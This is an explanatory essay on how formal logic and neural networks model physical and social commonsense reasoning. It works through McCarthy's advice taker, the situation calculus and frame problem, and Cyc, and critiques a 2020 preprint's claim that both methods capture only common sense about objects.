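# Common sense about people and common sense about objects: why logic and neural networks were said to capture only the second

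## Two kinds of common sense and two ways of building it into machines

Commonsense reasoning means drawing everyday conclusions that almost anyone would draw without specialist knowledge. For example, a pen that rolls off a table will land on the floor, and a guest who has just been insulted may leave early. Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have tried to build machines that reach such conclusions, mostly by one of two methods. Some write down what people know as statements in formal logic and have a program derive conclusions from them. Others train neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure adjusts over many examples. A 2020 paper claimed that both methods can model common sense about physical action, but that neither can model common sense about human interaction. Judging that claim requires understanding how each method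 works and deciding what it means to say that a method "cannot" model something.

### Objects and people

Physical commonsense is everyday reasoning about objects, substances, space and the effects of physical actions. Anyone who sees a vase slip off a shelf expects it to break. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) include four things in physical commonsense: the attributes of objects (size, weight, softness), spatial relations (such as "inside"), simple laws (such as gravity), and affordances (what one can do with an object).

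Social commonsense is everyday reasoning about what people want, believe, feel and expect of one another, and how they will respond. A colleague whose proposal the boss has just rejected is probably disappointed, and this is a bad moment to tease him. This example and the vase both come from *Repurposing of Resources* (2021), a paper on everyday problem solving and crisis management. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023) defines the term more narrowly, by norms and customs such as saying "thank you" to be polite. Song and colleagues use "implicit social reasoning" to cover both norms and inferences about other people's mental states. The wider sense is more useful here because a person can know every rule of politeness and still fail to notice that a guest is upset.

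Reasoning about a single object can require both kinds of common sense. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used the example of a piece of string. Any child knows that a string can pull an object but not push it and, as Minsky pointed out, that the owner will be annoyed if you steal the string.

Some decisions need both kinds of common sense. *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) gives the example of a robot waiter at a party who is asked for wine and sees a dead cockroach at the bottom of the glass. Physical common sense is enough to predict that the wine will cover the cockroach without removing it, and that whoever drinks may get it in the mouth. But that prediction alone gives the robot no reason to stop pouring. It also needs to know that people find insects in drinks disgusting, that the guest expects a clean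 glass, and that the guest has not looked and will take whatever the waiter offers. Davis and Marcus add that a sensible robot need not have a stored fact about cockroaches and wine glasses, because it could infer one from more general knowledge when needed. This is demanding, because somebody has to supply both the general knowledge and a mechanism strong enough to apply it to this case.

Naive physics is people's untaught theory of how objects and substances behave. It differs from the physicist's theory in aim as well as accuracy. Davis (1990), in *Commonsense Reasoning*, gives a typical rule, which has no numbers but is precise enough for a cook: a kettle of water on a flame heats up, and the higher the flame, the faster it heats.

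Folk psychology is the corresponding name for people's untaught theory of minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes it as the everyday way of explaining intentional actions by mental states, above all beliefs and desires. For example, the guest reaches for the glass because she wants wine and believes that the glass is clean. If her desire or her belief were different, the prediction would change too. Psychologists call the underlying ability theory of mind. Other authors, including Gunning (2018) in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, written for the US military research agency DARPA, prefer the terms "intuitive physics" and "intuitive psychology".

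Philosophers dispute whether folk psychology is a theory. On one view, people understand others by applying a network of general principles about mental states. The main rival, simulation theory, holds that they do so without any such principles, by something like putting themselves in the other person's place. The dispute matters to anyone who hopes to write folk psychology down, because if simulation theory is right, there are no existing principles to record. A written list of principles might still yield the right predictions.

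The line between the two kinds of common sense is also partly cultural. Davis concedes in his chapter *Automating Common Sense* that AI's theories come almost entirely from people with a modern Western education, and that the sharp division between physical and psychological phenomena would have looked unnatural in many times and places.

### How a logic-based program reaches a conclusion

A logic-based program uses fixed rules to derive new statements from ones that people have written. In an example from Davis and Marcus, the program starts with three statements: Lassie is a dog, every dog is a mammal, and mammals are furry. It combines the first two to get "Lassie is a mammal", then uses the third to get "Lassie is furry". This is called deduction, and its conclusions are true if the starting statements are true.

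Much everyday inference is uncertain. In an example from *Automating Common Sense*, someone finds the mailbox empty and concludes that their spouse is already home. That is a reasonable guess, but the mailbox may be empty because no post came that day. One way logicians allow for such cases is the default, a rule that holds unless something cancels it. Birds fly, so a robin flies, but an explicit statement that penguins don't fly blocks that conclusion for them.

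The computer scientist John McCarthy began the attempt to build common sense out of logic. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed a program called the advice taker. McCarthy had presented the idea at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky, though later writers usually date it to 1959. Its appeal was that anyone could improve the program's behaviour by telling it something, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. McCarthy counted a program as having common sense if it deduced for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew.

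His worked example is a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program starts with facts about places:

at(I, desk); at(desk, home); at(car, home); at(home, county); at(airport, county)

It also has the facts that one can walk around the home and drive around the county, and a rule about walking, given here with descriptive names in place of McCarthy's single letters:

walkable(area), at(start, area), at(end, area), at(I, start) → can(go(start, end, walking))

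The rule means that if one can walk around an area, the start and the end are both in it, and I am at the start, then I can walk from the start to the end. With "home" as the area, "desk" as the start and "car" as the end, every condition on the left matches a statement in the stock, so the program may add that I can walk from the desk to the car. A similar rule about driving lets it add that, once at the car, I can drive from home to the airport. Under another rule, going somewhere results in being there, and a further rule chains the two actions into a plan. The last premise is that if a plan leads to something I want, I should do its first step. Since the stock contains want(at(I, airport)), the program derives do(go(desk, car, walking)), and deriving that command starts the walk.

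In the discussion printed with the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called it half-baked. He asked whether a taxi might be cheaper and where the premises gave the time of the flight. His most serious objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory has to find the sixteen or so that bear on the problem, and McCarthy had put that off to another paper. McCarthy replied that he meant the example as an aid to thinking about kinds of reasoning, that the logic was faultless even though nobody could guarantee the premises, and that solving the conceptual difficulties at this simple level would make it easy to add complexity. This is a fair answer to the point about the taxi, but it leaves the selection problem unsolved, and that problem is as serious for facts about cars as for facts about colleagues.

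Nobody commented on the fact that the example has only one person in it. The "want" in the premises is the traveller's own goal, and nobody else's wishes or beliefs affect whether the plan works, so the first demonstration of common sense in logic was a demonstration of physical common sense.

### How a neural network reaches a conclusion

In a neural network nobody writes the rules. Suppose that a network has to predict whether a guest will accept a glass of wine. It has two inputs, "the glass is full" and "there is an insect in it", each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The simplest possible network multiplies each input by a number, called its weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability p with the formula

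p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Both weights start at 0, so the score is 0 and the prediction is 0.5 for any glass. The first training example is a full glass with an insect, which the guest refused. The network predicted 0.5 when the right answer was 0, so the training procedure lowers the weight of each input that was present by the error, 0.5, to −0.5. The next example is a full glass without an insect, which the guest accepted. The network now predicts 0.38, which is 0.62 too low, so the procedure raises the weight for "full" by 0.62, to 0.12. The weight for "insect" stays at −0.5 because there was no insect. After these two examples, the network gives a full glass a probability of 0.53 without an insect and 0.41 with one. More rounds of training widen the gap between these probabilities.

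Real networks link enormous numbers of such units in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as inputs to the next. The training procedure calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It learns from passages of writing and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A language model may well answer correctly that the guest will refuse the glass, although it contains no line about guests and cockroaches that somebody could look up.

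In 1958 McCarthy mentioned a program that already learned by adjusting weights, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved the weights it gave to various factors in judging a position. He did not expect this method to lead to common sense. He thought that interesting behaviours were extremely rare among all those a "nerve net" could be set to produce, and that a small change in an abstract idea had no simple counterpart in the net. Training on vast amounts of data has since got round the first difficulty. The second still separates the methods, because a programmer can correct a logic-based program by changing a sentence but usually has to retrain a network to correct it.

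### What "cannot model social commonsense" may mean

The claim could mean that the method cannot represent the knowledge, which would call for another method. It could mean that the method can represent the knowledge but nobody has yet provided it, which would call for more work or more data. Or it could mean that systems with the knowledge still give bad answers, which would call for a better way of using it.

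McCarthy and Hayes (1969) drew an early distinction of this sort in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They separated three kinds of representation: those that could be true of the world, those in which one can state the facts one actually has, and those that can also express the reasoning used to solve a problem. A description of a person as a machine with a list of internal states, each of which follows from the last state and the incoming signals, could be true. But it would be useless to the waiter, because we never know anyone well enough to list the states. Our knowledge of objects is normally partial too. McCarthy and Hayes give the example of a gas, where nobody ever determines the position of a single molecule and engineers get by with pressure and temperature.

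There is a better argument that minds are harder to represent in logic than objects. Ordinary logic always allows one name for a thing to be replaced with another, so if John is in Sacramento, he is in the capital of California. But if John thinks the capital is Los Angeles, he may know that he is in Sacramento without knowing that he is in the capital. Davis concluded that knowledge and belief must be represented with a quite different structure from time, space and physics. He also listed three general types of representation for knowledge and belief that researchers had already developed. So folk psychology needs extra logical machinery, but this does not show that logic cannot express it.

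The expression reading is harder to defend for neural networks. A large enough network can approximate practically any relation between inputs and outputs, so an obstacle in principle would have to lie in what the network receives or how it is trained. Song and colleagues see one such obstacle in language models learning from text, without bodily experience. But they apply this argument most strongly to physical common sense, where they class failures as fundamental, while they class failures in theory of mind as limitations of particular applications. This is nearly the reverse of the 2020 claim that neural networks capture common sense about objects but not about people.

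Both methods have trouble getting enough common-sense knowledge, because people seldom say what everyone knows. Doug Lenat, who spent decades directing the hand-coding of everyday knowledge, told Communications of the ACM that common sense amounts to tens of millions of rules of thumb that people almost never state. One of his examples, quoted in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024), is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. People leave facts about bodies and objects unstated at least as much as facts about motives, which fill novels and newspapers. In the logical tradition, however, the shortage has been worse for social knowledge. Davis and Marcus found in 2015 that hardly anyone had worked on social institutions or on large parts of folk psychology.

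A logic-based program fails on performance when it contains the right premises but cannot find them, or cannot finish the derivation in reasonable time. A language model can also fail despite having the relevant knowledge. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 brainteasers that people find trivially easy, attributes models' errors to shortcuts that work in most contexts but fail in unusual ones, rather than to missing knowledge of the world. Test results need careful interpretation, however, because questions meant to test common sense may test something else. Do and colleagues had annotators sort samples from two popular question sets, and about 27 per cent of one sample and 56 per cent of the other required facts that people would normally look up, such as whether electrons are smaller than mesons. The language models they tested scored 4 to 7 percentage points lower on the questions that did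 need common sense.

The 2020 claim is also a comparison between the two kinds of common sense, so a method that fails equally on people and objects does not support it. The questions of expression, supply and performance are therefore applied twice in each of the nine cases that follow, once to social common sense and once to physical common sense.

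## A 2020 claim and the rule-based system built on it

*Machine Common Sense* (2020), by Alexander Gavrilenko and Katerina Morozova, claims that formal logic and neural networks can model only common sense about physical action, which it places at "the logical level of physical actions". For common sense about how people deal with one another, it proposes an expert system, a program that applies rules of thumb to a user's problem and explains its advice. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper only as a preprint, and no one seems to have published a reply.

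### The DARPA paper with nearly the same title

The preprint is easy to confuse with Gunning's October 2018 DARPA concept paper on machine common sense. Gavrilenko and Morozova cite that paper, and the first two sentences of their abstract closely follow its wording, including the phrase "a broad, potentially unbounded problem". But Gunning's plan covered objects and people together.

Gunning outlined two possible programs. The first would learn about objects, places and agents (beings that act on their own goals) from experience, as a child does. Developers would test it against what infants understand by 18 months. Psychologists test this understanding by showing infants impossible events and measuring their surprise, and the program would have to signal surprise at the same events. The milestones for objects include expecting an unsupported object to fall. Those for agents include recognising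 that they have goals, that some help and others hinder, and that they cannot see everything. The second program would learn by reading the Web, and developers would test it on question sets from the Allen Institute for AI about both physical and social interaction.

Gunning considered machine common sense unsolved, and thought that perhaps the most critical gap was the lack of concepts grounded in perception and movement. When asked whether an elephant fits through a doorway, a person probably runs a quick mental simulation, which the programs of the time could not do. This is a weakness in reasoning about objects, so Gunning's diagnosis does not support the view that existing methods could handle objects and failed only on people.

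### The reasons for the claim

Gavrilenko and Morozova's abstract gives one reason, which is that modelling human interaction requires understanding people's motives and the rules of their behaviour. That is true, but it only identifies the knowledge the task requires. Modelling a kettle requires knowledge of heat, and this does not imply that logic cannot model kettles.

In their conclusion they credit neural networks with ever more accurate recognition and synthesis of images and speech, and count this as progress on physical common sense. But recognising a vase in a photograph is perception, whereas physical common sense starts with expecting the vase to break if it falls. Gunning had described better evidence, a network that Facebook researchers trained on videos of simulated and real block towers until it could predict whether a tower would collapse, though this was only one kind of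 scene. As for logic, Davis and Marcus had listed both physical processes and interpersonal interactions among the domains that researchers were far from understanding completely. The claim therefore overstates how well logic and neural networks capture common sense about objects, whether or not it is right about people.

Gavrilenko and Morozova also say they found no public method for modelling interpersonal common sense. By 2020, however, logicians had developed theories of what people know about one another's knowledge, other researchers had formalised parts of everyday psychology, and the ATOMIC project had crowdsourced inferences about motives and reactions. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) had sketched how a program might interpret a threat in the film *The Godfather*. *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense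 Stories* (Rashkin, Bosselut, Sap and colleagues, 2018), which Gavrilenko and Morozova include in their references, had used neural networks to infer characters' motives and emotions. None of this work amounted to a complete method, but the same was true of the work on objects.

### From proverbs to a knowledge base

The proposed system starts from what Gavrilenko and Morozova call heuristics. Four simple ones are "Do not lie to yourself", "Excess is always expensive", "Do not provide services you are not asked for" and the principle that whatever leads to development is useful. They concede that each is vague alone, but expect that someone who checks a decision against all four will avoid more bad outcomes.

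In one situation that Gavrilenko and Morozova work through, K. gets a dog because her daughter dreams of having one, although the head of the family is unhappy about it. At first the girl trains the dog and takes it for walks, but she tires of getting up early and K. has to take over. There are taxes, vet's bills and special food to pay for, K. has less time for exercise and friends, and nobody knows where to leave the dog during holidays. In the end it goes to distant relatives. Gavrilenko and Morozova apply two of their rules to the case. "Do not lie to yourself" means that the family should have assessed its needs and means honestly, and should have thought about the grief when the dog eventually dies. The rule about development supports getting a dog if it will bring lasting joy and everyone will help to look after it.

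This is sensible advice, but neither rule contains the knowledge needed to predict the story, which is that children often lose interest in a new pet, that a parent usually ends up with the neglected chore, and that somebody who objected at the start is unlikely to volunteer. The reader already knows these things, but a program that had only the rules would not, so it could not tell whether the family was deceiving itself.

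Complex heuristics are more informative because they connect a person's character with their actions and the consequences. For example, the lower someone's morality, the less grateful they are for help. Such rules can be chained, as in the example of M., who has written with contempt about people who trusted him. One rule is that arrogance is a sure sign of low moral development, and another is that people of lower morality use less civilised methods to defend their interests. The system would therefore warn M.'s partners not to expect him to consider their interests. Gavrilenko and Morozova identify M. as Mark Zuckerberg and consider the history of Facebook a complete match for the rule, but they knew that history before they applied it. They also suggest that lost trust may be why a technology site put Facebook first on a list of companies that would not survive until 2020, although Facebook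 was thriving when their preprint came out.

They went through 400,000 entries to find their rules. They kept a rule if it appeared in several sources and a deliberate search found no condition under which it failed. More than seventy rules remained, which they sorted into four groups covering relationships, other situations in life, building models of individuals, and explaining results. For the rule that people who speak with less restraint have more problems, they list twelve sayings, attributed to sources from Confucius to Mark Twain. Such agreement does not show that a rule has no exceptions. For example, customers who complain loudly sometimes get their money back.

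A deeper problem is that sayings are a poor source of common sense if Lenat was right that people almost never state it. Sayings record advice that people thought worth giving because others tend to ignore it. Gavrilenko and Morozova want to teach their rules to people, and they cite divorce rates as evidence that competent professionals often cannot solve the problems of daily life. What they call common sense is closer to wisdom, which many people lack, than to the conclusions almost anyone would draw. A robot waiter could follow all seventy rules and still pour wine over the cockroach, because none of the rules they print covers what guests find disgusting.

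### How the program would reach and explain its advice

Decision trees, which Gavrilenko and Morozova call heuristic algorithms, determine which rules apply and when. The program asks about the user's goal and the obstacles to it, which may be external (money, time, materials) or internal (health, thinking, morality, willpower). Each answer selects a branch. For example, if the plan depends on other people, the program applies a rule that such plans are much less likely to succeed. It therefore looks for ways to rely on them less and assesses the people the plan still needs.

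It makes that assessment using a personal model, which describes someone by four traits: health, common sense, morality and willpower. Gavrilenko and Morozova chose these because they change slowly and because people notice them when judging one another. Morality and common sense are also the two axes of a chart for deciding how far to trust a partner.

The user would see only a conversation about a situation like their own, with the decision tree hidden inside it. Gavrilenko and Morozova expect people to write some of these conversations in advance and neural networks to generate others. The program would let the user replay the situation with different choices. It would check whether each decision was rational and complied with moral values, and how it affected gains and losses, health, emotions, reputation and time. Finally, it would give a recommendation and explain it.

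### What the authors tested

Gavrilenko and Morozova built a prototype called BrainTrix and report that it could "reasonably predict the outcomes of relationships". They do not say how many outcomes it predicted, how many it got right, or how well people did on the same cases.

Their one experiment with numbers concerned a way of measuring fairness, which they treat as a component of morality. They recruited 207 people in 15 groups of friends, colleagues or relatives. After excluding anyone who had known the others for less than a year, and any group with fewer than three members, they had 82 people in ten groups. The members of each group rated one another's fairness from 1 to 10, and the average served as the benchmark. Each person then rated their own fairness directly. They also said how far they would be guided by statements such as "The end justifies the means". The indirect score was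 the lowest that a person received on any statement:

aᵢ = minⱼ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is person i's score on statement j. A high score must mean rejecting an unfair principle, since otherwise the minimum would not be the worst answer. Someone who scores 9 on one statement and 4 on another gets a 4, because Gavrilenko and Morozova hold that a person's least moral actions determine their moral level.

People's direct ratings of themselves differed from the group's average by 1.76 points, and the indirect scores by only 0.49. This is some evidence that the indirect scores are closer to friends' opinions. But if most people get a 7 or an 8 from their friends, a program that gave everyone 7.5 would also come close, so the indirect scores need to be compared with the scores from such a program. The experiment tested a questionnaire, not whether the rules predict what people do or whether the program gives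 better advice on human interaction than a logic-based program or a neural network would.

### Whether the rules are a third method

The 2020 system, a set of written rules with a program that draws conclusions from them, looks very much like the logical method that Gavrilenko and Morozova reject. Davis and Marcus use a category wider than formal logic, knowledge-based approaches, for any system in which experts craft the representations and the inference engine by hand. The 2020 system clearly belongs in this category, among the informal approaches, which rest largely on intuition and anecdote. Davis and Marcus warn that such theories can become vague, and that the research can be reduced to striking anecdotes and demonstrations that work on a handful of examples.

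Some of Gavrilenko and Morozova's heuristics are looser than formal logic, as they could argue in reply, but the complex ones relate the direction of change in one quantity to the direction of change in another. "The lower the morality, the less the gratitude" has the same form as "the higher the flame, the faster the water heats." Davis and Marcus call reasoning with such relations, known as qualitative reasoning, a particularly successful form of mathematically grounded common sense. A rule about gratitude that is precise enough for a program to apply is therefore a symbolic rule, and a working system built from such rules would be a counterexample to the claim that symbolic methods cannot model human interaction. A rule too vague for a program to apply would leave the social reasoning to the user.

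Cyc, the project that Lenat started in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge by hand, makes it easier to see what logic can express. Cyc itself began with if-then rules in the style of expert systems, and by the late 1980s it had a much richer logical language. An example from Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, concerns a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? The program has these rules, all of them true by default:

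- People love their children, and a daughter is one of them.
- Learning that someone you love has achieved something important makes you happy.
- You smile when something makes you happy.
- Taking a first step is an important achievement.
- If you see an event, you know who did what.

In logical notation the first half of the first rule is

∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

which means that for every x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. The program begins by assuming the opposite of what it wants to establish, namely that the parent is not smiling. It then combines the rules with the facts of the case. The girl is the parent's daughter, so the parent loves her. The parent sees her walk, so the parent knows that she did it, and since she has never walked before, this is her first step and an important achievement. The parent is therefore happy,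 and is smiling. That contradicts the assumption, so the program rejects the assumption and answers yes. It can show each step to anyone who asks why.

Every step in this argument is about love, knowledge, happiness or achievement, so the logical method can express at least some social common sense. The example proves no more than that, because Lenat and Marcus chose the rules to suit the question. Writing enough rules to answer questions in general takes far more work. Cyc's tens of millions of hand-written assertions took about 2,000 person-years, whereas the 2020 system has some seventy heuristics. Using the rules is also hard. Cyc's general theorem prover, which could in principle handle any question, ran out of time on more than a million consecutive queries, and Lenat's team eventually switched it off. Cyc relies instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoners. One of them looks up whether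 Austin is in the Milky Way from a list of locations worked out in advance, because slow inference is a problem for questions about places as well as questions about parents.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) says that Cyc has had a lukewarm reception outside its own company, possibly because it is a closed system. Gunning judged that Cyc had not become a generally useful source of common sense, mainly because its sharply defined symbols never quite match the concepts people have. That objection applies at least as strongly to a system that scores people on morality and divides them into smart and silly.

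Such a system also leaves out what people believe about their situation. The waiter cannot tell from scores for morality or willpower whether the guest has noticed the insect. *Who Knows What?*, which extends a story-understanding program called Genesis, deals with this by giving each character a separate record of what they know. The first version adds to the record only the events that happen while the character is on stage, as in a play.

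Researchers have also combined rules about people with neural networks. *Modeling Human Mental States with an Entity-based Narrative Graph* (2021) uses rules of the form A ⇒ B to infer the mental states of characters in short stories. A neural network weights each rule for the particular story, and the program chooses the set of conclusions that best fits the weighted rules. Some rules cover changes of state, so a character's feelings in one sentence affect what the program infers about the next.

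## Moving a cup: the logic of physical action

Gavrilenko and Morozova had some reason to say that logic can capture physical action. Logicians have a theory of action with which they can work out exactly what follows from moving a cup from a table to a shelf. People also seem to agree more about how objects behave than about many other everyday matters, which is one reason Pat Hayes, McCarthy's co-author, proposed in 1978 that the formalising of common sense should begin with objects. Davis later added that scientific physics gives the formaliser a large body of reliable knowledge. He also noted that replacing one name for a thing with another can change whether a statement about someone's beliefs is true, a problem that doesn't arise for physical facts such as a cup's weighing 300 grams.

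### Situations, fluents and actions

The theory is the situation calculus, which McCarthy proposed in 1963 and developed with Hayes in their 1969 paper. A situation is the state of the world at one instant. A fluent is anything that can differ from one situation to another, such as whether the cup is on the table. An action leads from one situation to the next. If S0 is the situation at the start, the program might begin with two facts:

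on(cup, table, S0); on(saucer, table, S0)

In McCarthy's airport example, the statement at(I, desk) did not specify when it was true. Here every statement about something that can change includes a situation, so the cup can be on the table in one situation and on the shelf in the next without contradiction. The expression result(move(cup, shelf), S0) stands for the situation that results when someone moves the cup to the shelf in S0.

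The program also needs axioms, general statements that it takes as given. The first is a precondition axiom:

possible(move(x, y), s) ⇔ x ≠ y ∧ clear(x, s) ∧ room(y, s)

This means that in any situation s, someone can move x to y if and only if x and y are different things, nothing is standing on x, and y has room for it. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, gives a very similar axiom for stacking toy blocks. An effect axiom then describes what the action achieves:

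possible(move(x, y), s) → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s))

If it is possible to move x to y, then x is on y after the move. If the program is given the facts that the cup is clear and the shelf has room, it derives that the cup will be on the shelf after the move. Each possible action in a situation leads to a different next situation, so the possible futures form a tree. The program can also plan by searching this tree for a situation in which the goal holds. The plan is the sequence of actions that leads to that situation.

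### What stays the same

After the move, the saucer is still on the table, but this does not follow from the axioms, because they do not rule out that moving the cup also sends the saucer to the floor. McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem. They ran into it in an example about people, in which one person looks up another's number in the telephone book and calls them at home. To prove that the two would talk, they had to add the assumptions that, after looking up the number, the caller still has a telephone and the other person is still at home.

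Such additions are called frame axioms. One of them would be

on(z, w, s) ∧ z ≠ x → on(z, w, result(move(x, y), s))

which means that moving x leaves any other object z where it was. The difficulty is the number of them. Brachman and Levesque (2005) put it at about 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents, because a fluent may need one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. They point out that an object keeps its colour when somebody opens a door, uses the phone or elects a new Prime Minister of Canada, and a program has to be told all of this. With 50 actions and 20 fluents there are 1,000 pairs of an action and a fluent. If each action changes two fluents, 100 of those pairs are real effects, and the other 900 may take as many as 1,800 axioms to record that nothing happens.

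In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a much more compact solution, which has one axiom for each fluent. This successor-state axiom lists everything that can make the fluent true or false. For "on" it is

possible(a, s) → [on(x, y, result(a, s)) ⇔ a = move(x, y) ∨ (on(x, y, s) ∧ ¬∃z a = move(x, z))]

Under this axiom, x is on y after any possible action a if and only if a moved x to y, or x was already on y and a did not move x anywhere. Suppose a cup and a saucer are on the table, and the action is moving the cup to the shelf. The cup is then on the shelf, by the first condition. It is no longer on the table, because the action moved it somewhere else. The saucer is still on the table, by the second condition, provided the program represents moving a cup and moving a saucer as different actions. The axiom also covers phone calls and elections without mentioning them. For 20 fluents, 20 such axioms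 replace as many as 1,800. The 50 precondition axioms, one for each action, are still needed.

This brevity depends on the list being complete. If a programmer later adds the action of tilting the table, the program will conclude that the cup stays on it at any angle until somebody revises the axiom for "on". *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) says that successor-state axioms solve the problem of writing the knowledge down but leave a separate problem of inference. The program still has to carry each unchanged fact forward from one situation to the next. For 20 facts and a plan of ten steps, that makes up to 200 small inferences, most of which establish only that a fact has not changed.

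Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 that a seemingly simpler approach, assuming by default that nothing changes unless something forces it to, can give the wrong answer even in a very short story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. We expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait and the victim to die. But the default equally allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait, so that the victim survives, because this merely exchanges one unforced change for another. A successor-state axiom for "loaded" excludes this second outcome, since waiting is not on its list of actions that unload a gun.

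### Everything that might prevent an action

Under the precondition axiom, the move is possible whenever the cup is clear and the shelf has room, but the cup might be glued to the table. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat, which nobody can do if an oar is missing, a rowlock is broken or the oars are the wrong size for the rowlocks. However many conditions the programmer writes down, somebody will think of another, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. Davis gives the example of a car that will not start if there is chewing gum in the ignition or a potato in the tailpipe.

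McCarthy's remedy was to put all the obstacles into one condition:

(∀z ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s)) → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s))

If nothing prevents the move, x ends up on y. Further axioms list things that would prevent it, such as another object on top of x. The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those it can deduce from its facts, an assumption McCarthy called circumscription. If it is later given the fact about the glue, it withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary deduction never withdraws a conclusion, because whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

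McCarthy's main example was the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat for two. He imagined a dunce who suggests using a bridge upstream, then a helicopter, and who objects to the official solution because a sea monster might swallow the boat. The puzzle does not exclude any of these, but sensible people ignore them. McCarthy did not think that probabilities explained this, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they have thought of sea monsters. He also warned that this interpretation is safe to assume only in puzzles, and that at a real river it is a conjecture, so a cautious program would look for more facts before acting on it.

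### Five conditions and an apology

Davis and Marcus regard the theory of action as well understood for domains that meet five conditions:

- Events are atomic. One happens at a time, and only the states before and after it matter.
- Every change results from an event.
- Events are deterministic, so the earlier state and the event together fix the later state.
- There is a single actor, and any other events come from the environment.
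- Knowledge is perfect. The reasoner knows, or can calculate, everything relevant about the starting state and about events from outside.

An empty cup in a room with one person meets them all. Suppose instead that Ann has let Ben down. She apologises to Ben, and Ben forgives her. Let forgiven(x, y, s) mean that in situation s, x has the forgiveness of y. Following the pattern of the cup, and leaving out the condition that the action is possible, we get

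forgiven(x, y, result(a, s)) ⇔ a = apologise(x, y) ∨ (forgiven(x, y, s) ∧ a ≠ wrong(x, y))

After any action, y has forgiven x if and only if x has just apologised to y, or y had already forgiven x and x has not just wronged y again. Logic can express this rule as easily as it expresses the axiom about the cup. But the rule is false, because it makes Ben's forgiveness as automatic as the cup's arrival on the shelf.

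The obvious repair is to make forgiving an action that Ben performs. The program can then describe the story correctly, as an apology followed by an act of forgiveness, but it can no longer plan correctly for Ann. The branches in the tree of situations normally stand for the choices of a single actor. When the program searches for a situation in which Ben has forgiven Ann, it finds the plan "apologise, then forgive" and treats the second step as Ann's choice. To plan correctly, it must predict what Ben will choose, which requires axioms about what he wants and believes, including his beliefs about Ann.

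The assumption of determinism also fails, because the same apology may work on Tuesday and fail on Friday. The expression result(a, s) stands for exactly one situation, so the theory needs to replace it with a set of possible outcomes, preferably with probabilities, and a plan has to provide for each of them. The theory could keep determinism by assuming that Ben is predictable to anyone who knows enough about him, but it would then have to give up perfect knowledge, since Ann does not know how hurt he is or whether he will think she means it. The program would have to consider many starting situations at once, and it would need actions that gather information, such as asking a mutual friend how Ben is feeling.

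Ben's anger may also fade over a week in which nobody does anything about it, but under a successor-state axiom he stays angry until one of the listed actions changes that. The event calculus, a related notation designed for stories, avoids this by letting the programmer exempt a fluent from staying the same and specify how it changes over time. Davis describes its use for a hot-air balloon, which climbs at a constant speed V while the heater is on and so is V × t higher after a time t, but nobody has a formula of that kind for anger.

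An apology is hard to treat as an atomic event because it takes time. Suppose Ann is halfway through apologizing to Ben when he frowns, and she starts again in different words. If the whole apology is one step, the theory contains no situation in which Ben frowns. A programmer can divide the apology into sentences and glances, but each of these is a new action with its own preconditions and effects.

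McCarthy and Hayes noticed a further problem, which affects reasoning about people more than reasoning about cups. They imagined asking a man how he would feel tonight if he were to challenge someone to a duel tomorrow morning and the other accepted. He might answer that he cannot imagine the state of mind in which he would do it, and that his feelings would depend on whether the words had come out inexplicably or somebody had given him a drug that made him belligerent. Where a cup ends up does not depend on why someone moved it, but the effect of an apology depends a great deal on why Ann is making it, or on why Ben thinks she is. The programmer can include Ann's reasons in the description of the situation, but then has to supply a theory of reasons.

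Circumscription does not remove the difficulty either. We can easily write that Ben forgives Ann unless something prevents it, but forgiveness often has unmentioned obstacles, which are rare when moving a cup, so the same method of guessing will be wrong much more often about forgiveness.

### What the extensions cost

Logicians have gone beyond all five conditions. Davis and Marcus say that a great deal is known about domains with continuous change, simultaneous events, chance events and incomplete knowledge, and about domains with several agents, who may cooperate, compete or ignore one another. Decision theory also provides a way to compare courses of action, by weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. Logic can therefore express the apology, although this requires most of these extensions at once.

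Even a modest physical extension, with no wishes or opinions to represent, makes the axioms harder to write. Davis gives the example of a builder of block towers who can use two hands independently. The axioms, in a notation of McDermott's, now have to give every action a start and an end. The block that a hand picks up must be clear when the action starts, but the block it goes onto need only be clear just before the action ends, since the other hand may be clearing it in the meantime. Another axiom must state that a hand holds its block throughout. There are more kinds of axiom than in the situation calculus, each is more complicated, and they are apparently much harder for automated planners to use.

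Davis warns that frame axioms tend to interact badly with additions to the theory, including theories of knowledge and belief, which logicians have mostly developed separately.

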